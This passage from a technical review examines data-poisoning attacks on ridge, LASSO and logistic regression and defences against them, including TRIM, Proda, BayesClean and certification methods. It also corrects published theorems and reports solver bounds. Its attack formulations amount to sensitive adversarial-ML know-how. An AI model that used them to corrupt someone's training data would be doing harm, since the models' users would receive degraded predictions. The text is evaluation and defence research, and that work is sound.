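The solver, KNITRO, looks for a local maximum. Unlike gradient ascent, it adjusts the poisoning points and the model's parameters together, so it need not retrain the model at every step. According to Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, the resulting attacks beat the 2018 gradient attack in almost all cases. This proves that the gradient attack often missed the global optimum in those experiments. The new attacks may miss it too, because a local solver gives no upper bound on the attacker's objective.

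Şuvak and colleagues solve for the poisoning points either all at once or in batches. In the batch version, the solver optimises a few points, adds them to the training data as fixed records and moves on to the next few. They introduced batching partly to avoid poor local maxima. Its weakness is that the solver optimises each batch for a training set that lacks the later ones.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues corrected this by placing all the poisoning points in the training set from the start and re-optimising one batch at a time, keeping a change only if the clean error rose. This raised the error by between 1.7% and 7.8% on the house price data, and by less than 1% on the healthcare data, which have only three numerical features.

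### Categories as yes-or-no choices

The earlier attacks left categorical features unchanged or rounded fractional values afterwards. Şuvak and colleagues tried rounding and found no improvement. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues give the solver one variable per category, restricted to 0 or 1, and require the variables in each group to add up to 1, so every invented house belongs to exactly one neighbourhood.

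Yes-or-no variables help the solver because, if $x$ can only be 0 or 1 and $w$ has finite bounds, McCormick's inequalities force $z$ to equal $wx$ exactly. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of categorical features. With 19 such features of five categories each, one poisoning point has about $1.9\times10^{13}$ possible combinations, not counting its numerical features.

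To bound the weights, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues study how far added points can move the ridge solution. The idea is sound, but the theorem is incorrect as printed. It gives the intercept a range that depends only on the responses. This is because the proof equates the intercept with the mean response, which is valid only when the features have mean zero. In this report's first example, with four clean points on $y=x$ and an added point at $(1,0)$, the theorem puts the intercept between 0.4 and 0.6, but the OLS intercept is $2/17\approx0.12$, and a small ridge penalty barely changes it.

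The bound on the weights has a separate problem. The theorem states it using the largest singular value of the clean feature matrix, a measure of how much the data vary in a given direction, but the proof uses the smallest. With two complete one-hot groups the columns are redundant, so the smallest singular value is zero and the formula limits every weight to zero. A solver that enforced these limits would exclude real attacks, and its certificate would cover only the rest. The bound $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$ derived above avoids both problems.

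Even with bounds, the commercial solver Gurobi found a certified optimum only with one poisoning point and at most two features of each type. With up to three points, it took a long time to improve on its first solutions, which were no better than those found by optimising the numerical features locally. On data sets of the size used in earlier work, it never got past the first relaxation.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore fall back on a heuristic:

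1. Optimise the numerical features in batches with a local solver.
2. For each poisoning point, pick the category with the largest weight in every group, which pushes the prediction up as far as possible. Do the same with the smallest weights to push it down.
3. Keep whichever version puts the prediction further from the point's response, provided the clean error rises, and refit the model.
4. Optimise the numerical features again.

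The third step needs its condition because distance alone does not reliably predict damage, as with Nopt. The heuristic considers only two of the many possible combinations for each point.

The experiments use 300 training records, with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features for house prices, and 3 numerical and 38 categorical features for healthcare. The highest poisoning rate, 20%, appears to mean adding 60 points to the 300, which makes them 16.7% of the final training set. The house-price attack would then have 2,100 numerical values to choose. The table compares test errors with those from the batch method of Şuvak and colleagues, averaged over ten runs with all features included.

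| Stated rate | House prices: earlier, new | Gain | Healthcare: earlier, new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0118, 0.0125 | 5.2% | 0.0041, 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| 8% | 0.0154, 0.0163 | 6.0% | 0.0073, 0.0075 | 2.7% |
| 12% | 0.0191, 0.0201 | 5.5% | 0.0122, 0.0124 | 1.9% |
| 16% | 0.0241, 0.0251 | 4.0% | 0.0183, 0.0186 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.0290, 0.0304 | 4.6% | 0.0254, 0.0257 | 1.2% |

The gains are consistent but small. They are percentages of the total error, and would be somewhat larger as percentages of the damage, which is the increase over the clean model's error. At the highest rate, the new method took 1,312 seconds on house prices, compared with 884 for the earlier one.

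The gain depends heavily on the penalty. The figures above use a $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation on the clean data. With a weaker penalty, $\lambda=0.1$, the gain on house prices was 11% to 31% on test data. A strong penalty probably limits every attack to similar damage, whereas a weak one lets good and bad local maxima differ more. If so, the shortfall of local methods could be largest for lightly regularised models. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues have no upper bound on the damage, and write of their solutions that "we do not know how close they are to the optimal solution".

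### Changing responses within a budget

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, first posted in February 2026, covers the budgeted attack mentioned earlier, which changes only the responses of existing training points. The budget limits the sum of squared changes, and the learner uses the elastic net.

Because the features are now known numbers, the products of weights and features disappear from the equations. The LASSO part of the penalty is still difficult because it has kinks. The algorithm handles the kinks by computing gradients at several randomly chosen nearby points and combining them into one step.

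The experiments use artificial data with 50 features and between 50 and 250 training points. With 100 training points and a budget of about 3% of the squared size of the responses, the attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to 16.8, averaged over five data sets. The best of 2,000 random attacks reached 11.3. The theory requires 101 sampled gradients per step in this case, which took 34 seconds, but using only five gave an error of 17.0 in 3 seconds.

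The convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, so these runs don't give an upper bound on the attacker's objective either. A bound would be easy to get for plain ridge regression. The attacker would maximise a convex quadratic function, as in the maximum-cut construction, but over a ball instead of a box, and standard methods find the global optimum of that problem. Comparing the algorithm's result with that optimum would be a quick test of how close it gets.

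### Ceilings for logistic regression

The most informative dual bounds so far come from Costa and colleagues (November 2026), who attack a classifier, logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The attacker adds points with fixed labels, half from each class, and chooses their features to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data.

The stationarity condition is harder to handle than in ridge regression because it contains the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. For each data point, let $\theta$ be the score in favour of the wrong class and $\alpha$ the probability the model assigns to that class. The point's loss is $\log(1+e^\theta)$, and for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

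$$\log(1+e^{\theta})+\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)-\alpha\theta\ \ge\ 0,$$

with equality only when $\alpha$ is the probability that belongs to $\theta$. Requiring the sum of these expressions over all the data to be at most zero therefore forces every $\alpha$ to be correct. The products $\alpha\theta$ would make that requirement non-convex, but the stationarity condition implies that they add up to $-2\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, where $\beta$ holds the model's coefficients. After the substitution, a single convex inequality does the work of all the S-shaped equations.

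Costa and colleagues then replace each product of $\alpha$ and a poisoning feature with a new variable, which makes the stationarity condition linear. The only non-convex constraints left are one equation per poisoning point, and the clean data no longer appear in them.

They compared this model with the direct one on eight data sets, using the open-source solver SCIP with a limit of one hour per run. The table shows the results when the number of poisoning points is 5% of the number of clean points. The second column is the number of poisoning points times the number of features, calculated from the published sample sizes. The gap is the difference between the ceiling and the loss of the best attack found, as a percentage of that loss.

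| Data set | Feature values to choose | Gap, direct model | Gap, convex reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragments | 27 | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Banknotes | 84 | 42.9% | 18.5% |
| Breast biopsies | 90 | 227.1% | 62.0% |
| Stock market | 114 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Orange juice purchases | 160 | 55.3% | 19.9% |
| Radar signals | 165 | 45.6% | 18.3% |
| Colleges | 204 | 66.4% | 23.1% |
| Spam | 3,933 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

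The reformulation improved the ceiling in every case, though on the stock-market data the improvement is too small to show. With the direct model, an hour of branch and bound never beat a simple formula that requires no optimisation, so the gaps in the third column come from that formula. None of the 128 runs, across all data sets, attack sizes and versions of the two models, certified an optimum. Even the smallest problem, with three poisoning points and nine features, had a gap of 9% after an hour.

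Extra preprocessing, which took up to 435 seconds on average for the spam data, narrowed the coefficients' ranges to between 18% and 67% of their original width, but the upper bounds from the reformulated model hardly changed. This was because $\alpha$ for the poisoning points, which appear in the remaining non-convex equations, could still take almost any value from 0 to 1.

A small gap can leave room for a much more damaging attack. The stock-market model predicts little better than chance, and its clean loss can't exceed 260, the loss from assigning a probability of one half to all 375 training days. The best attack found reaches a loss of 262, and the upper bound is 273. The gap is only 4.2% of the total loss, but the bound allows several times the damage that the attack does. A gap measured relative to the damage would be more useful to a defender.

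Local search found attacks much faster than SCIP. Five runs from random starting points took less than a second in total on seven of the data sets, and the attacks lowered test accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. On the spam data, the local attacks reached an average loss of about 908 at the lowest poisoning level and 998 at the highest, over five splits of the data. SCIP's best attacks on one of those splits reached 913 and 999. This suggests that SCIP is useful mainly for its upper bound on the loss, since its attacks are about as strong as those from local search.

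Costa and colleagues suggest that their approach may extend to other models with a convex loss. Linear regression is harder because the residual $r_c$ takes the place of $\alpha$. Unlike $\alpha$, which is a probability and always positive, $r_c$ can have either sign, and the limits on the new variables depend on that sign. The solver would therefore need an extra binary variable for each poisoning point. That seems manageable for small attacks, but none of the four works tries it.

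### What a certificate would add

Finding a stronger attack gives a lower bound on how far the earlier one fell short of the optimum, but an upper bound on that shortfall requires a dual bound. The four works provide no dual bounds for regression attacks of realistic size, so it remains unknown whether the 2018 gradient attack typically achieves 90% of the worst case or 30%. The black-box comparison described earlier shows that it achieved at most about 56% in one case.

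Proofs of global optimality would help even if they covered only small problems. A researcher could run gradient ascent on regressions with one or two features, where a solver can finish, and measure how far the result falls short of the global optimum. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report that global solutions on small data sets beat local ones, but their local attacks kept the categories fixed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping at a local maximum.

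An unfinished run can also be useful to a defender, because its upper bound is valid whenever the solver stops. On the glass data, the worst possible training loss lies between 33.4 and 36.4, so a defender who can tolerate a loss of 36.4 doesn't need a proof of optimality. But the bound applies only to the attacker in the model. In the logistic-regression study, that attacker has to split the poisoning points between the two classes, and an attacker who gave them all the same label might exceed the bound.

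The corresponding restriction in ridge regression, that the responses are fixed in advance, would be simple to remove. Using only responses of 0 and 1 does not weaken the optimal attack, so one binary variable per poisoning point would be enough to represent each response.

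## Trimmed regression and other defences

In the attacks described so far, the learner trains on every point it receives. To defend against poisoning, it can instead look for a large subset of the data that a single model fits well, and ignore the rest. Jagielski and colleagues published one such defence, TRIM, alongside their attack.

### How TRIM works

The defender has $N=n+p$ training points and knows that $p$ of them are poisoned, but not which ones. TRIM then alternates between fitting a model and choosing points:

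1. Pick $n$ of the $N$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every training point, including those left out, and keep the $n$ points with the smallest squared residuals.
3. Refit the model to these $n$ points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

Neither step can raise the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure has to stop. The only proven limit on the number of rounds is the number of subsets, $\binom{N}{n}$, which is enormous for real data. In practice, Jagielski and colleagues needed a few dozen rounds at most.

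The earlier example has four clean points on the line $y=x$, at $x=0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23$ and $1$, and one poisoning point at $(1,0)$. TRIM keeps four of the five points, so it can start from any of five subsets.

| Point left out at the start | First fitted line | Residual of $(1,1)$ | Residual of $(1,0)$ | Point left out next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $y=x$ | 0 | $-1$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(0,0)$ | $y=0.364+0.182x$ | 0.455 | $-0.545$ | $(1,0)$ |
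| $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ | $y=0.083+0.5x$ | 0.417 | $-0.583$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ | $y=0.074+0.444x$ | 0.481 | $-0.519$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $y=0.2+0.1x$ | 0.7 | $-0.3$ | $(1,1)$ |

From four of the five starts, TRIM drops the poisoning point after one round and recovers $y=x$ exactly. From the fifth, it drops the clean point $(1,1)$ again and stops. The mean squared error on the clean points is then 0.175, nearly three times the 0.061 from training on all five points without a defence.

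The defender can avoid this trap by running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss. In the example, the probability that five independent starts all fail is 1 in 3,125. Starting from the line fitted to all five points also works here.

### Least trimmed squares

Statisticians have studied the same problem since 1984, when Rousseeuw introduced least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of the $n$ smallest squared residuals. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) writes it as a minimum over both the parameters and the subset. With the learner's penalty added, that is TRIM's objective:

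$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{I:\,|I|=n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i\in I}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

TRIM's alternation is not new either. Fast-LTS, a standard algorithm by Rousseeuw and Van Driessen, repeats the same two steps from many starting subsets. Jagielski and colleagues describe their contribution as applying trimming to penalised regression under attack.

They also state, without proof, that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the global minimum. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) proves this for regression that may ignore $k$ of its data points. Finding the best fit is NP-hard, and so is getting within a constant factor of the lowest loss, even if the algorithm may ignore a constant factor more points than $k$. *Outlier detection in regression* (2023) also reports that least trimmed squares is NP-hard and hard to approximate,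 and that practitioners mostly use heuristics.

Like the results for the attack, these results concern worst-case data sets and allow the number of features to grow. With a single feature, exact algorithms by Hössjer and by Li take polynomial time, according to *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009). For more features, *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) develops a method for the ridge-penalised version that uses branch and bound, as global solvers do for the attack.

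The attacker and the defender both settle for local optima. The attacker can still do some damage this way, but the defender loses the guarantee that Jagielski and colleagues proved, because it covers only the global minimum.

### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Let $\alpha=p/n$ be the ratio of poisoning points to clean points, with $\alpha<1$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the global minimum of the trimmed problem, and $\theta_0$ the model trained on the clean data $D$ alone. The theorem states that some subset $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points satisfies

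$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\ \le\ \Bigl(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Bigr)\,\mathcal L(D,\theta_0),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the clean training loss, penalty included. The factor in brackets equals $1/(1-\alpha)$.

The proof begins with the clean data set, which is one of the subsets the defender could choose. The best subset therefore has a loss no higher than $\mathcal L(D,\theta_0)$. At most $p=\alpha n$ of its $n$ points are poisoned, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are clean. The clean points' squared errors sum to at most the subset's total, and averaging over $(1-\alpha)n$ points instead of $n$ gives the factor.

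An $\alpha$ of 0.2 corresponds to a poisoning rate of one sixth and gives a factor of 1.25, the figure that Jagielski and colleagues quote. At a poisoning rate of 20%, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The theorem needs no assumptions about how the data arise or what the attacker does, but it does not cover the remaining $\alpha n$ clean points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on $D'$ must be close to the error on all the clean data when $\alpha$ is small, whichever points $D'$ contains. This does not follow, because the points in $D'$ were selected for their small residuals.

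A small data set shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the clean points are three copies of $(0,0)$, one point at $(0.1,0)$ and one at $(1,1)$, and the attacker adds $(1,0)$, so that $\alpha=0.2$. OLS on the clean points has a mean squared error of about 0.0016. The defender must keep five of the six points. Dropping $(1,1)$ leaves five points with response 0, which the line $y=0$ fits perfectly, so this is the global minimum. The theorem holds, since the other four clean points have no error. But the model is wrong by 1 at $(1,1)$, so its mean squared error on all five clean points is 0.2, which is 128 times that of the clean model. OLS on all six points would have had an error of 0.051 on the same clean points.

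When one clean record at $x=1$ is contradicted by one poisoned record, the defender cannot tell from the residuals which is clean. In real data, the records at risk belong to small groups that follow a different pattern from the majority, such as patients with a rare genotype. An average over all test cases can hide a large error for such a group.

The theorem is also weaker for penalised models, because the right-hand side then includes the penalty term. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged that this could allow a larger increase in error, but knew of no attack that achieved it.

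Other methods offer stronger guarantees but rely on assumptions about the data. In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) assume that the feature matrix is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few underlying quantities explain most of the variation in the features. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues requires uncorrelated features of equal variance. When Jagielski and colleagues ran that method on data that violate this assumption, its error reached 63,087 times that of an undefended model.

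### TRIM, Huber regression and RANSAC in the 2018 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against OptP, the strongest version of their gradient attack, and compared it with three established methods:

- Huber regression replaces the squared error with a function that grows only linearly for large residuals, so distant points pull less strongly on the fit.
- RANSAC fits a model to a random sample and counts the points that lie far from it. If there are too many, it discards the model and draws another sample.
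- RONI, developed for spam filters, trains with and without each point and rejects points that make the predictions worse on a small validation sample, which may itself contain poisoned points.

The differences were large for ridge regression on house prices. The table gives each error as a multiple of the unpoisoned model's error. The values for Huber regression, RONI and TRIM were calculated from ratios in the paper.

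| Defence | Error relative to the clean model | Average time on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.22 | |
| Huber regression | about 198 | 7.86 s |
| RONI | about 71 | 15.69 s |
| RANSAC | 4.66 | 0.33 s |
| TRIM | about 1 | 0.02 s |

Huber regression and RONI performed worse than no defence. The paper reports that TRIM's error was within 1% of the clean model's for ridge and LASSO on all three data sets, but elsewhere it reports this only for most experiments. For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's error was 6.42% lower than the clean model's, which can happen because trimming also removes unpoisoned points that fit badly.

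These figures predate the correction to the defence code mentioned earlier, so TRIM's real margin is probably wider than 1%. The ranking of the other methods does not depend on that code.

Jagielski and colleagues again attribute the failures to the poisoning points' similarity to the clean data. That cannot be the whole explanation, since TRIM removes points only because their residuals are large. If TRIM restores the clean model, most of the damaging points must lie far from the clean fit, even if their features look ordinary.

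For Huber regression, leverage is a more likely cause. The method limits the effect of a point's vertical distance from the plane, but not of extreme feature values, so a point in a corner of the feature space can still tilt the plane. RANSAC has a sampling problem. The smallest sample Jagielski and colleagues tried had 25 points, and at a 20% poisoning rate only about one such sample in 265 contains no poisoning points. Larger samples are almost never clean, but 25 points are very few for a model with 275 features.

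The comparison favours TRIM in two ways. The defender knew the exact number of poisoning points, and the attacker optimised them against a learner with no defence. An attacker who knows about TRIM would put the trimmed fit into the inner problem, but the 2018 experiments do not include such an attack.

Knowing $p$ matters because TRIM keeps exactly $N-p$ points. If the defender's estimate is too low, some poisoning points have to stay in the training set. If it is too high, TRIM discards clean points, starting with the ones that fit worst.

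### Proda: many small samples

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, which introduced the Nopt attack, also proposes the Proda defence. The defender draws many random groups of $\gamma$ points and fits a model to each. For each model, the defender finds the $n$ points in the whole training set that are closest to it and refits the model to them. The defender keeps the set with the smallest mean squared error.

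This amounts to one round of TRIM from each of many small starting samples. If the poisoning rate is $r$, a group is entirely clean with probability of about $(1-r)^\gamma$. To miss a clean group with probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the defender needs

$$\beta=\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-r)^\gamma\bigr)}$$

groups. In the example with four clean points on $y=x$, groups of two are enough. With $r=0.2$ and the paper's $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the formula gives 12 groups. Any clean pair determines the line $y=x$, so Proda almost always avoids the local optimum that can trap TRIM. It does not help in the example with the lone honest point at $(1,1)$, where the global minimum is itself the harmful model.

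The method becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because $\gamma$ has to be at least $d+1$ to determine a model with $d$ features.

| Group size $\gamma$ | Groups needed at a 20% poisoning rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 38 |
| 28 | 5,946 |
| 50 | 806,646 |
| 276 | about $6\times10^{27}$ |

The last row is the minimum for the full house-price data. The paper used only three to eight features per data set in its defence experiments, citing computational limits.

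The paper nevertheless presents Proda as faster than TRIM, describing Proda's running time as "logarithmic" and TRIM's as exponential in the worst case. The number of groups in Proda is logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ but grows exponentially with $\gamma$, and hence with the number of features. The exponential figure for TRIM is the $\binom{N}{n}$ limit, which nobody has shown TRIM to reach. In the paper's table, TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average and Proda takes 807 seconds with groups of 50. Both times are estimates, obtained by dividing iteration counts by 1,000 per second, although the text gives the speed as 1,000 per microsecond.

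The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. For bike sharing, the paper reports an error of about $10^{-19}$ after Proda, compared with 0.015 for the clean model. An error that small is a perfect fit up to rounding, which no defence could achieve on new cases when the clean model cannot. The paper appears to measure the error on the points that Proda selected for fitting well, so the figures do not show how well the defended model predicts. By that measure, TRIM has a lower error than Proda for small groups, and the two errors converge as $\gamma$ increases.

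Proda also needs the poisoning rate, and the paper recommends assuming 20% when it is unknown. Underestimating the rate is clearly harmful. When the true rate was 20%, assuming 10% gave an error of 0.075 on house prices, compared with 0.005 for the correct assumption and 0.10 with no defence. Overestimating the rate appears safe, but this is less certain because discarding more points lowers the error on the remaining points whether or not the discarded ones were poisoned.

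### BayesClean: rejecting points by predictive uncertainty

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that when poisoning points resemble clean data, earlier defences become much less effective and can do worse than no defence. They propose BayesClean, which does not require knowing the number of poisoning points or having a trusted set of clean ones.

BayesClean fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean $\mu$ and a variance

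$$\sigma^2=\frac1{\hat\beta}+x^\top\Sigma\,x .$$

The first term is the noise level estimated from the data. The second reflects uncertainty about the weights, summarised in the matrix $\Sigma$, and is larger for points with unusual features. The defender rejects points whose responses lie more than a fixed number of standard deviations from $\mu$ and trains on the rest. The printed rule compares $|y|$ with $|\mu+c\sigma|$, which would accept every point with response 0. The surrounding text describes an interval around the mean, so the condition should presumably be $|y-\mu|\le c\sigma$.

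The number of rejected points therefore depends on the data. If OLS replaces the Bayesian fit in the example with four clean points on $y=x$, the poisoning point lies 1.12 standard deviations from its prediction and the clean point $(1,1)$ lies 0.78 from its own. A limit of one standard deviation removes only the poisoning point, while a limit of two removes nothing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues keep the limits fixed across data sets and poisoning rates.

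Poisoning points that do not fit the model raise the noise estimate, which widens the interval. The wider interval protects honest points from rejection when the poisoned fit has moved away from them, but it also lets more poisoning points through.

In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoning points when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though it was given their exact number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%. TRIM probably fails because so many poisoning points pull the fitted line towards them, until clean points have the larger residuals. On four real data sets, BayesClean was competitive at low poisoning rates and better than most alternatives above roughly 20% to 30%. An alternative that relies on a small trusted data set also did well on three of the four.

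BayesClean is therefore most useful at rates higher than those in the 2018 experiments. But the attacker in these tests did not know which defence the learner used, so the tests do not show how well BayesClean would work against an attack designed to evade it.

### Certified bounds for regression

Experiments can only test a defence against known attacks. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of harm. It can take the defence into account, unlike a dual bound on an attack against an undefended learner.

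Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate certificates of this kind for classifiers that remove outliers before training. On the task of distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, with 30% poisoned data, a filter that used the true centre of each class kept the error below a certified 7%. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. TRIM, Proda and BayesClean face the same difficulty, because each uses possibly poisoned data to decide which points to reject.

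For regression, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) certifies individual predictions by taking the median of many models' predictions. Suppose the defender trains 101 models on separate parts of the data. An attacker who corrupts ten parts controls ten predictions, but the median still lies between the 41st and 61st of the original 101 values. If those two values are close together, the attacker can hardly change the prediction. In the paper's experiments, the method guaranteed the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when the attacker corrupted 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker corrupted 4%.

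The method needs a lot of data, because each model is trained on only a small part of it. Dividing the 467 clean records of the 2018 experiments into 101 parts would leave fewer than five per model.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the mean squared error of the whole model. At every training step it computes intervals that contain all the parameter values an attacker could produce, and from these it derives upper and lower bounds on the error. The regression experiment uses small neural networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units, to predict household electricity use. The bounds remain informative even when the attacker may alter all 10,000 training points, but only because the certificate assumes a limit on how far each point can move. The certificate applies to a particular training configuration, and the bounds loosen as the attacker's limits or the learning rate increase.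 It does not cover an attacker who can add points anywhere in the feature box, as in the 2018 attack.

Interval methods can also fail to certify a safe model, because the intervals include parameter values that no real attack produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to avoid this failure and describes its method as the first general one for standard training procedures that is both sound (it never certifies an unsafe model) and complete (it certifies every safe one). Exactness probably limits the size of problem the method can handle, as it does for certified attacks on ridge regression.
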